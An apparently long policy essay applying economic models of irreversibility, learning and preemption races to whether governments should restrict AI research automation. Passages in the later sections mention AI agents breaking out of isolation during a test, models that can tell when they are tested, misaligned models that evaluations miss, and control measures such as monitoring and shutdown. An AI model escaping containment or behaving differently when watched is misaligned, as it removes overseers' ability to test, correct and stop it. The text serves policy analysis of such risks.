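Climate economists were comparing two irreversible losses in the 1990s, long before anyone proposed restricting AI research automation. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for roughly a century, and companies can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild. According to the OECD chapter on quasi-option value, the damage may also grow while a government waits to learn more.

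Arrow and Fisher's result seems to imply that a country should pollute less now if it expects to learn more about the damage later. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined what happens when investment in pollution control is irreversible too. A country might then emit less today to avoid permanent damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid owning equipment it turns out not to need.

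*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) describes an earlier version of Kolstad's model, in which pollution is permanent and people learn more about its net cost between the first period and the second. If a country can recover everything it spends on pollution control, faster learning lowers emissions in the first period, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. If even part of the spending is sunk, faster learning could raise or lower them. Kolstad also found in related work that temporary emission cuts were better than permanent ones.

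### Pindyck's sunk costs and sunk benefits

Robert Pindyck measures both irreversibilities in money. Acting early has a sunk cost and also what he calls a "sunk benefit", which is the lasting damage it prevents.

Pindyck (2001) works through an invented case in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. For $2 billion, a government can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. At an interest rate of 4%, ending the emissions is worth $2.5 billion, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should do it now. However, in ten years the government will learn whether the yearly damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability. The policy is worth its cost only if the damage is above $16 a ton.

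Waiting saves $1.330 billion in today's money, because the government pays later and has an even chance of never paying at all. It also causes $1.243 billion of extra damage. Most of this comes from the ten years of emissions, and the rest comes from later emissions if the damage turns out to be low and the government never adopts the policy. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, a margin so narrow that a change in either irreversibility can reverse it:

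| Case | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Lost by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution disappears at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| The government can recover 90% of the cost after ten years | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

The third case is the most relevant to AI. A policy that is cheap to reverse is worth adopting early, even though the government may later regret it. But partial reversibility may not be enough. If the government could recover less than 62.5% of the cost, it would never reverse the policy, and acting now becomes the better choice only when it could recover about 75%. A right to repeal a restriction on AI research automation would likewise be worth little if most of the damage to a country's lead or its investment happened before the repeal.

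In the last case, the worst outcome is worse than before, yet waiting is more attractive. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", after Bernanke's bad news principle. With the average damage unchanged, only the low-damage outcome affects the timing, because that is when the government would regret having acted. If the damage is high, the government adopts the policy in ten years and stops all further emissions. The principle depends on the government still being able to act after waiting, which it would not be if it lost control of AI systems in the meantime.

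In the 1998 paper, the government can act at any time, and the damage per ton follows a geometric Brownian motion. With the same cost and emissions, the government should act when damage reaches $16 a ton if there is no uncertainty, $32 if volatility is 20%, and about $60 if it is 40%. The threshold doubles at 20% volatility, as it did for Dixit and Pindyck's investor. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, a later note, corrects the paper's solution for quadratic damage but confirms the linear-damage solution that produces these figures.

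In this model, more uncertainty always means a longer delay in adopting the policy. Pindyck explains that adoption commits a country to a future path of lower emissions, while waiting a little longer commits it only to a little more pollution. He adds that the result depends on how irreversible environmental policy is, and that his assumption of complete irreversibility may be extreme.

For AI research automation, restricting could be a smaller commitment than waiting. A three-month pause with a fixed end date commits a government to very little. If AI software is doubling in quality every two weeks, as it eventually does in Chan and colleagues' model, waiting three months allows six doublings. Pindyck's argument for delay is therefore stronger against a permanent statute adopted while progress is slow than against a short pause during rapid self-improvement.

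Saphores and Carr also studied sunk investment in reducing a pollutant that accumulates, and found that the best time to act depends on the type and level of uncertainty. When uncertainty about the environment is small, the two irreversibilities work in opposite directions and there is no simple rule. When it is large enough, a country should cut emissions immediately. So this theory does not imply that uncertainty is always a reason to wait, or always a reason to act.

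### Epstein's condition

Clearing the forest and launching automation were all-or-nothing steps, after which new information was useless. But many policies are matters of degree. A country can emit somewhat less today and cut further later, or let AI do some research tasks but not others. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gave a general condition for how expected learning should affect such choices. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates that condition for a product that may prove harmful.

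Let a be the amount of a risky activity today, and let p be the probabilities that people will assign to the possible outcomes once they have seen the new evidence. J(a, p) is the best result they can then achieve, and Jₐ is how much that result changes if they do slightly more of the activity today. Better evidence spreads p further from today's probabilities, but its average stays the same. Three cases follow:

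- If Jₐ is concave in p, a graph of it curves downwards, and people who expect better evidence should do less of the activity today.
- If Jₐ is convex, the graph curves upwards, and they should do more.
- If it is neither, the answer can differ from one kind of evidence to another.

This is Jensen's inequality again, because spreading out p raises the average of a convex function and lowers the average of a concave one.

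An invented example shows how expecting to learn more can justify less caution at first. In each of two periods, emitting an amount x brings a benefit of 100x − x²/2. At the end, the damage is θ/2 times the square of total emissions, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A government that will never learn θ should emit 50 in each period. One that will learn θ between the periods should emit 60 in the first, then 100 if emissions are harmless or 20 if harmful.

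Expecting to learn raises today's emissions from 50 to 60 because it lowers the average damage from one more unit. Without learning, total emissions are 100 and θ averages 0.5, so one more unit does 50 of damage on average. With learning, the government cuts total emissions to 80 in the harmful case, which occurs half the time. One more unit does 80 of damage in that case, or 40 on average.

In this example, irreversibility means that the government can't emit less than zero in the second period. That limit makes no difference in the case above, but it matters if θ is either 0 or 4. A government that expected to learn θ and could remove pollution later should emit about 43 in the first period. Since it can't remove any, it should emit only about 33. A government that expected to learn nothing should emit 20. Irreversibility lowers first-period emissions here, but the ability to cut back later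 raises them by more.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that this is a problem for climate policy. Epstein had given one sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect and another for its opposite, but even the simplest model of warming satisfies neither. Ulph and Ulph derived a different condition under which the effect holds. In the working-paper version, they also added learning and irreversibility to an empirical model by the economist David Maddison. For most parameter values, a country that expected to learn about the damage should cut emissions less now than one that did not.

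The right amount of early precaution also depends on attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues contrast a "learn then act" strategy, which saves effort that may prove unnecessary, with an "act then learn" strategy, which reduces the risk people will face later. They find that expected learning justifies more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more someone saves today when the future becomes riskier. With the standard utility functions that have constant relative risk aversion, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1. A society with a value of 0.5 should therefore take more early precautions when it expects to learn, while a society with a value of 2 should take fewer, even though it dislikes risk more.

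Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, defend the older result, arguing that both the irreversibility effect and Epstein's theorem apply more widely than economists had recognised. But they find that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

For AI, the choice depends mainly on how far a government could cut back automation after learning that it was dangerous. The prospect of better evidence may be a reason to allow more automation now if the government could cut back sharply, but it is a reason to hold if the government could not, as in the original launch-or-hold example.

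### When the evidence comes after the point of no return

In the models so far, damage builds up gradually. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, add a tipping point that triggers irreversible damage. They note that sunk costs often affect the best policy more than irreversible damage does, and they re-examine that result under different kinds of tipping point. The damage starts either when the problem reaches a critical level or when a random event triggers it. People can also be uncertain about both how the problem will develop and when it will cross the tipping point.

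*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) uses the example of Asian carp, an invasive fish that has spread north through the Mississippi River and could reach the Great Lakes, where it would probably be impossible to eradicate. Keeping the carp out also has large sunk costs. Two thresholds therefore matter: the point at which the damage becomes irreversible, and the point at which the problem is serious enough to justify the sunk cost of a response.

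Suppose that officials can still eradicate the carp until 1,000 have reached a lake. If the response becomes worth its cost at 500 carp, officials will act in time. If it becomes worth its cost only at 1,500, they will act too late, even though they followed the economically correct rule. Sims and Finnoff call the damage avoidable in the first case and inevitable in the second.

In a talk on the same research, Sims counts political inflexibility as a further source of economic irreversibility. This could easily affect AI policy, because a legislature that expects a restriction to be hard to repeal will want stronger evidence before passing it. If it waits until AI research is going five times faster than before, but developers could lose control at three times, it will restrict automation too late, although its members may believe they have only postponed the decision. Making the restriction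 easier to lift would let the legislature act on weaker evidence.

### The launch-or-hold example with two irreversible losses

The launch-or-hold example needs a few changes to include both losses. Originally, launching immediately was worth 40, and holding until the government learned the truth was worth 80. Let k be the chance that holding permanently destroys the option to launch, perhaps because a rival takes an unassailable lead, and let X be the further loss if this happens. Let s be the chance that the government can still stop automation after launching it and discovering that it is dangerous.

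If the government keeps the option, holding is worth 80 as before. If it loses the option, holding is worth −X. On average, holding is worth 80(1 − k) − kX. Launching used to include an expected loss of 0.2 × 300 = 60 from the bad outcome. Since the government now avoids that loss with probability s, launching is worth 40 + 60s. Holding is therefore better when

k < (40 − 60s)/(80 + X).

If nobody can stop a launch and losing the option does no further harm, both s and X are zero and the limit is 0.5, so the government should hold unless holding is more likely than not to destroy the option. This case is very favourable to holding because the worst result of holding is that the country never gets the benefits of automation.

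If a rival launches instead, the country could end up worse off than if nobody had. Suppose there is an 80% chance that automation turns out well but the rival uses it to gain an advantage, and the country loses 75 as a result. There is a 20% chance that it turns out badly and the country loses 300, as it would have if it had launched automation itself. X is then 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 300 = 120, and the limit falls to 40/200 = 0.2.

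If the chance s of stopping a dangerous launch is 25%, the limit falls further, to 25/200 = 0.125. Once s reaches two thirds, launching is worth at least 80, so holding is never better, even with no risk of losing the option. A reliable way to shut down automation therefore strengthens the case for launching it. People who want both a shutdown mechanism and an early restriction need to explain why the mechanism might fail or take too long to build.

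The possibility of stopping a launch also changes the effect of learning. Information about the danger adds 60 to the value of holding if the option survives, and 60 to the value of launching if the government can still stop. The expected gains are 60(1 − k) for holding and 60s for launching. Learning therefore favours holding only if the probability that the option survives a hold is higher than the probability that the government can stop a launch. This is the irreversibility effect for a choice with two irreversible losses, and it can favour either holding or launching.

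The example still assumes that the government learns the truth during the hold. If it has only a 50% chance of learning it, holding is worth 50 before allowing for the loss of the option. With X at 120 and no way to stop a launch, the limit on k falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. If the chance of learning is below one third, the government should launch even if k is zero.

The value of k also depends on how long the hold lasts. If the chance of losing the option is 2% a month, a limit of 0.2 allows a hold of 11 months. At 5% a month, it allows four. If a hold needs a year to produce useful evidence, it is too long in either case.

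These figures are somewhat favourable to launching, because they exclude the possibility that a rival launches a more dangerous system after the country does. If a rival would do so anyway, the country would face part of X whether or not it launched, and launching would be worth less. Rivals' responses to each other's choices need a separate model.

### Whether the larger loss must dominate

The comparison still matters even if a permanent loss of control is far worse than losing a technological lead, because a worse catastrophe also increases the loss if a rival launches. With a catastrophic loss ten times as large, 3,000 instead of 300, launching is worth 20 + 80 − 600 = −500 if nobody can stop it. The loss if a rival launches, X, rises to 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 660. The limit on k is then 580/740, or about 0.78.

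| Loss in the bad outcome | Chance of stopping a launch | X | Hold if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 0 | 120 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 25% | 120 | 0.125 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 660 | 0.78 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 660 | 0.58 |

The larger catastrophe greatly strengthens the case for holding, but not enough to justify holding for every value of k, because a rival's launch could also cause the catastrophe. If it could not, X would be at most 60, and the government should hold even if it were certain to lose the option.

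The limit keeps rising with the size of the loss, as someone who thinks the catastrophe is almost infinitely bad might point out. In this example it approaches 1, because launching has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, while holding carries that risk only if the rival then launches. But this assumes the rival is no more dangerous than the country itself. If a careless rival had a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe, the limit would be about 0.44 for a loss of 3,000 and could never exceed 0.5, however large the loss.

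If the catastrophe is large enough, its size therefore almost cancels out, and the government mainly needs to compare how likely each choice is to lead to it. The chance is 20% × (1 − s) if the government launches and k times the rival's 40% if it holds. A government that trusts its own developers much more than a rival's has a reason to launch even if it cares only about avoiding the catastrophe. But this trust needs evidence, and a company or government in a race has an interest in believing that it is the safer one.

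A very large benefit matters more here than it did under Bernanke's bad news principle. If the good outcome rises from 100 to 1,000, holding is still better by 40 when the option survives, but the government loses much more when it doesn't. With the catastrophe back at 300 and X at 120, the limit on k falls from 0.2 to about 0.04. Someone who expects very large benefits from AI research automation should therefore tolerate much less risk of losing them permanently.

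The choice depends mainly on how likely the restriction is to destroy the option, whether the government could stop a dangerous launch, and how dangerous a rival's launch would be compared with the government's own. The chance of learning something useful matters a great deal when launching and holding look about equally good on current evidence, but much less when the danger already justifies holding. For example, with a loss of 3,000, reducing the chance of learning the truth from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit only from 0.78 to 0.77.

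### Deciding without reliable probabilities

One objection is that nobody can estimate these quantities. No country has ever lost the option to automate AI research, and the known incidents with AI agents are too few to show how often a dangerous system would escape control. Any precise value for k or s would therefore be partly a guess.

But a government doesn't need a precise value for k if it can tell whether k is above or below the limit. Suppose nobody can stop a launch and X is 120, so the limit is 20%. If officials' estimates of k range from 1% to 10%, they all agree that the government should hold. If their estimates range from 10% to 30%, better evidence about k could change the decision. They could try to get it by studying how quickly a rival would catch up during a restriction of a given length.

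Companies can also gather some evidence about s by running drills in which they shut down agents and measure how long it takes. Outside investigators can then check whether any copies are still running. A failed drill would be good evidence that s is low, but a successful one would not prove that people could stop a more capable system that was trying to evade them.

Leaving automation unrestricted doesn't avoid the problem either. In the original example, a government that can't estimate k still acts as though k were above the limit if it launches, and below the limit if it holds. Writing down the limit at least lets other people see what the decision assumes.

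Economists have also studied choices in which the probabilities are unknown. According to the OECD chapter, waiting may still be useful then, because it can reveal something about the probabilities. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, model people who dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. In their climate model, this aversion raises the best tax on carbon dioxide when nobody knows how likely a tipping point is.

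Unknown probabilities do not always favour restricting AI research automation, because the chance of losing the option, k, is unknown too. Suppose a government judges each choice by the worst plausible probabilities. It thinks the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as 40%, whether the country or a rival launches, and that k could also be as high as 40%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 300 and there is no way to stop a launch, launching is worth −40 in the worst case and holding is worth −30, so the government should hold. If k could be as high as 50%, holding would be worth −52.5, and by the same rule the government should launch.

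## Whether knowledge comes from waiting or from going on

Waiting has quasi-option value only if the government learns something from it. In the launch-or-hold example, a hold that reveals the truth with probability q is worth 20 + 60q, so it is better than launching only if q is above one third.

The government can also learn from a launch. If it soon finds out when a launch is dangerous and can then stop it half the time, launching is worth 70 instead of 40, and holding is better only if q, the chance that the hold produces an answer, is above five sixths.

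The timing of a restriction depends on where the information comes from. Some of it arrives with time even if people hold the technology where it is (learning by waiting), while the rest arrives only as people develop or use the technology further (learning by doing).

### Information that only development can provide

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information comes only from waiting. *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (Miller and Lad, 1984) considers the opposite case, in which a government can learn the effects of clearing only by clearing. It should then clear at least a small part now, according to the summary in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010). A. M. Freeman also reached this conclusion in 1984.

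Fisher and Hanemann accepted this, and thought its practical importance depended on two factual questions. One is whether development is the only source of the information. An oil company often can't tell whether there is oil off the Californian coast without drilling exploratory wells. Wild plants, however, can be studied without developing the land they grow on. They thought most disputes over wild land also involved information that could be gained without development, because the main uncertainty was about what development would destroy.

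The other question is how much development it takes to get the information. In the launch-or-hold example, suppose the government can run an irreversible pilot that automates a tenth of AI research in the first period. The pilot brings a gain of 2 in the first period and, in the bad case, a loss of 30 in the second. If the pilot is certain to reveal the truth, it is worth 2 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 76, nearly as much as learning the truth from a hold. If it reveals the truth with probability p, it is worth 22 + 54p. At p = 10%, the pilot is worth only about 27, and the government would do better to launch everything.

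Freeman assumed that even the smallest amount of development reveals everything. A tiny pilot would then be worth almost 80, against 20 for a hold that yields no information, so the quasi-option value of 60 would count in favour of the pilot. In the published version of their note, Fisher and Hanemann call the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. The finding is less robust as an argument for holding, because under Freeman's assumption it favours a small launch.

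Attanasi and Montesano think it is more realistic to assume that the chance of learning rises with the amount of development. The more trees people cut down, for example, the more they learn about whether a species will die out. They define a "testing value", the gain from being able to learn by developing as well as by waiting. Suppose the government learns nothing by waiting, and its chance of learning the truth equals the share of research it automates. The best share to automate is then two thirds, which is worth about 47, compared with 40 for a full launch. The testing value is about 7, and the government holds back a third of the research it would otherwise have automated at once. Attanasi and Montesano likewise find that the chance to test can lead a government to preserve more.

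### Research funded in stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give the strongest economic case for going on. They consider a project with a fixed series of stages, each of which reveals more about what the finished project will be worth. The sponsor pays for each stage as it comes, can stop at any point, and receives the benefit only after the last stage.

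To get a simple rule, they assume that the final benefit follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that σ shrinks in proportion to the expected remaining cost, C. The sponsor should go on to the next stage if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With no uncertainty, this is the ordinary rule that the benefit must exceed the cost. Uncertainty makes the sponsor less demanding. If the remaining cost is 100 and σ is also 100, an expected benefit of about 30 is enough. If σ is 200, the sponsor should continue even if the expected benefit is −100.

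A sponsor may have reason to start a project that it expects to do harm, because it can pay for the next stage to find out whether the prospects improve, and stop if they don't. An oil company may likewise pay for a seismic survey of a field that it expects to lose money on, since the survey is cheap and the results could change the company's mind.

The rule holds only if the sponsor can lose nothing but money along the way, as with a drug that has not left the laboratory. In AI research, a stage can do harm before the project is finished, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If each stage carried a 1% chance of a loss of 3,000, its expected cost would rise by 30. That correction would be too small if the harm also left the sponsor unable to stop, because the ability to stop is the reason for accepting a poor forecast.

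Some AI research is more like the seismic survey than the drug. A survey gives information about oil without extracting it, and testing an existing model gives information without making any model more capable. A government could therefore encourage such testing during a restriction.

### Why a quiet period is informative

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) argues for gradual adoption. In its model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology is by then.

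Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, with a constant hazard rate λ. Each year without a disaster therefore slightly lowers the chance that one is coming. In the main example, that chance starts at 20%, and the expected wait if a disaster is coming is 20 years, so λ is 0.05 per year. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

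A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The chance that a disaster is coming is μ, the chance of being unable to switch back is η, and the damage as a multiple of the sector's output is δ. Sectors where the technology could do little damage adopt it first, and the others follow as μ falls.

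The main example has a discount rate of 4%, a 50% chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. In the faster-growing case, the formula implies that only about 5% of sectors should have adopted the new technology after 20 years and about 30% after 40, so most adoption comes after year 40.

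Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows along with the technology. The formula divides lasting damage by ρ − gₙ, which is 0.014 for the slower-growing technology and 0.002 for the faster-growing one, so lasting damage counts about seven times as heavily for the faster one. Second, a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. If sector-by-sector taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

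Their result applies less directly to AI research automation than it might seem. In their model, the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so the government delays only its use. A restriction on AI research automation would delay the improvement itself, along with what people could learn from better models.

The model also assumes that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but they accept that early adoption might help learning or add to the risk. They suggest that later work could study trying the technology in a few sectors. They also assume that society is risk-neutral, and they leave out ways of preventing misuse, though these could make faster adoption optimal.

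A quiet period is reassuring only if the danger would probably have become apparent by now. If λ were 0.01 instead of 0.05, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the chance that the danger exists only from 20% to 17%. Standard evaluations have failed to distinguish ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones, so a quiet year in AI is probably weak evidence of safety. It would be even weaker if the danger appeared only above a level of capability that nobody had reached.

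### Adoption as a way of finding out

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and reaches a different recommendation. A regulator chooses how much AI the economy adopts in each of two periods, from 0 to 100%. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds this out after the first period equals the share adopted, so a regulator that allows no adoption learns nothing. Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which evidence of harm appears with a fixed probability regardless of how much AI is used, and he puts Acemoglu and Lensman's model in this category.

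Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period (no longer the damage multiple). The damage is larger than the benefit, so the regulator will abandon AI if it learns of the harm and still can. Adopting fully is then worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ were below 25%. One that will learn by adopting, and can reverse course, should adopt if μ is below about 39%. (The January 2024 draft prints a higher threshold, which doesn't follow from this expression.)

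The table applies Gans's model to these numbers. It shows how much AI the regulator should adopt in the first period, assuming a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting any harm.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
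| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

When people can learn only by adopting and can't reverse the adoption, an optimistic regulator should restrict adoption a little and a pessimistic one should allow a little. Their policies then differ much less than they would if neither expected to learn. In the last column, where the laboratory can provide the evidence and adoption is irreversible, even the optimist should wait.

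Gans doesn't claim that either laboratory study or real-world use is always the better way to learn. Laboratory results carry over when the process being studied works the same way outside the laboratory, which is why regulators test drugs and building materials before use. They carry over less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a laboratory study might show that generative AI makes schoolwork harder to assess, but not how teaching would adapt over several years.

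His argument is weaker for a loss of control. He considers harms like misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and sets aside the catastrophic risks of more general AI. In his model, damage in the first period is limited, and the regulator can always react afterwards. He also assumes a single regulator, though he notes that countries can learn from each other's adoption. This could lead each country to wait for another to adopt first.

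### A speed limit for firms that know more than regulators

In practice, companies learn about their own models before regulators do, and they gain more from success than they lose from harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that learning by doing can make things worse under these conditions. In their worst case, which they call "weak optimism", nothing goes wrong as a firm develops a technology, and its confidence grows just fast enough for it to keep going when a regulator with the same information would stop.

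In an invented example, a technology has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A firm is willing to develop it fully if that chance is below 25%, while the public would want the chance to be below 10%. Without more evidence, the firm doesn't go ahead. A harmless trial would detect the danger, if there is one, three times in ten. If the trial finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 23%, and the firm goes ahead. The trial therefore raises the chance that the firm fully develops a dangerous technology from zero to 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. A better trial, or a rule that required stronger evidence, would have avoided this.

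Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt Sam Altman's assurance, which they quote, that companies will make AI safe by releasing it gradually and learning from experience. They recommend that the regulator set a hard limit on how far a firm may develop a technology, and raise or lower that limit as it learns more. Below the limit, the firm pays no extra tax and can stop whenever it likes.

Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, adds learning by waiting. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. If a side effect appears only after people have used a technology at a certain level for long enough, neither rapid development nor waiting at a lower level would reveal it.

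Using only its own information, the regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. It then makes that path the firm's upper limit in each period. The limit is adaptive because it depends on what the regulator has learned by then. For example, it might allow one doubling of capability this year, then none next year if a test goes badly.

The paper's main theorem is that this limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever extra information the firm has and however much more risk it is willing to take than society. If the firm knows nothing extra, no rule can do better than the regulator's own path. If the firm knows more, it will go slower than the limit only when it has learned something that makes caution worthwhile even to it, and caution is then worth at least as much to society.

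A second theorem covers a technology with a finite number of levels. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is then the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace. Under other rules, a firm might stall in the hope of easier terms. Under the speed limit, a firm that stops early gives the regulator reason to think stopping was right, so the regulator has no reason to loosen the rule.

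The worst-case guarantee covers only the firm's information and appetite for risk. The regulator still starts with a single probability that the technology is dangerous, and if that probability is far too low, the limit will be too high. The model also has only one firm, so there is no rival who could ignore the limit. *Technology Speed Limits* leaves open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

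The paper says safety research can be included by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, which is lower at higher levels because harms are harder to fix there. Waiting then gives people time both to learn about the danger and to reduce it. The best limit would still be an adaptive cap.

### What a hold on AI research could settle

These models disagree partly because they assume different sources of information. For AI research automation, the source probably varies by question. But waiting alone teaches us little about any of these questions, as the recent history of AI measurement shows.

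METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Running stronger models on the same tasks would also give "16 hours or more". Measuring longer horizons requires writing longer tasks and finding out how long people take to do them. Fifty tasks of 160 hours each, with three people attempting every task, would take 24,000 working hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. This work doesn't need a more capable model, so it is a good use of a hold. If nobody pays for it, q could be close to zero however long the hold lasts.

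#### Whether research gains compound

Finding out whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner mostly requires learning by doing. Companies can learn a good deal from data on past work, as METR did with Anthropic's. During a hold, they could also give some research teams an older model and others the current one, then compare how much each team gets done with the same number of chips. That would measure what current models add to research, but not whether the next generation would add more.

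The most direct way to learn whether progress will speed up or slow down is to let automated research continue and time the improvements. If the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months with the average values in Chan and colleagues' model, or 5.4 months with the low value of r at which progress slows. Even with perfect measurements, the government would need about eight months to see which was happening. In the fast case, progress would reach ten times its present speed about nine months after that. Real measurements would take longer, since even METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide confidence interval. The evidence improves as the time left to use it runs out, which favours measuring the early, partial stages of automation as closely as possible.

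#### How productive safety research is

People can learn about this during a pause in the technology, provided that they do the research. A company could plant hidden faults in copies of an existing model, ask its safety researchers to find them, and repeat the exercise six months later with new faults. If the share they found rose from 40% to 70%, the pause would have produced better methods and evidence of how fast those methods improve. If it stayed at 40%, the government would have learned that a longer pause was likely to achieve little.

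Research on today's models would still leave two questions open. AI systems may come to do much of the safety research themselves, but researchers can learn how much this would speed up the work only by studying stronger systems. Methods that work on today's models may also fail on later ones, which is the problem Gans describes with laboratory results. This problem is serious in AI because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside the test.

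#### Whether control methods work on stronger models

Control methods aim to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring it, limiting its access or shutting it down. During a hold, companies can test these methods on the models they have, as OpenAI did in its 11-day pause. They can also use an older model to monitor a newer one, to imitate a future in which the monitor is weaker than the system it watches. But they would have to extrapolate from these tests to draw any conclusion about much stronger models.

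Someone has to build a stronger model to get a direct answer. A developer could train one, keep it isolated and bar it from doing AI research until the tests were complete. This is the pilot from the launch-or-hold example, and its value depends on the isolation, which failed for OpenAI's agents in July.

Suppose the pilot is certain to reveal whether the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the pilot has a probability e of causing the whole loss instead of a tenth of it. With a loss of 300, the pilot is worth 76 − 54e. A hold with an even chance of revealing the danger or its absence is worth 50, so the pilot is better if e is below about 48%.

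With a loss of 3,000, even a perfectly contained pilot is worth only 2 + 80 − 60 = 22. Holding is now worth 80q, because a government that learned nothing would go on holding. Holding is therefore better than a perfectly contained pilot if q, the chance that holding reveals the truth, is above 27.5%. If e is above about 4%, the pilot is worse than never automating AI research.

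## Rivals who may not wait

A government that holds back to learn more can use what it learns only if no rival has launched in the meantime. In the launch-or-hold example, the chance of a rival launching first was a fixed number, k. But a rival also decides when to launch, partly by guessing what the government will do, and both may launch earlier than either would like.

### Preemption, and an exception

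Preemption means acting early because a rival who acts first would take most of the prize. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for companies adopting a new technology. In an invented example, two companies are preparing the same product. Launching first is worth 5 for each month of preparation, up to 60 after 12 months, and launching second is worth 20. A company with no rival would take the full 12 months. But a company that expects its rival to launch in month 12 would rather launch in month 11 and be sure of 55. The rival would then prefer month 10, and so on back to month 4, when launching first is worth 20, the same as launching second. The companies then earn 40 between them, when they could have earned 80 by waiting.

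Uncertainty can sometimes keep rivals from rushing. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) summarises a result by Helen Weeds (2002) that two companies competing for a winner-takes-all patent may both delay if the patent's value and the research's success are uncertain enough, like marathon runners who pace each other and put off the sprint.

Suppose the research costs each company 45, and the patent will prove next year to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. If one company starts now, the other joins immediately, because it would otherwise probably lose the patent. Each then has an even chance of winning a patent worth 100 on average, for an expected profit of 5. If both wait a year and race only if the patent is worth 150, each expects a profit of 0.5 × (75 − 45) = 15, so neither wants to start now.

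Both companies can wait only because neither gains much by starting first. If one could win before its rival responded, starting now would be worth 100 − 45 = 55, and neither could safely wait. The exception may not apply to AI developers, because they can keep their progress secret and a small lead could become a large one if research accelerates.

### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan applies preemption to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Two equally matched states compete to deploy it. The first to do so pays a cost I and wins a prize V, of which the other state gets a share S, probably close to zero. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both states suffer a loss D. The two positions are worth

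leading: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a state compares them. Each state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

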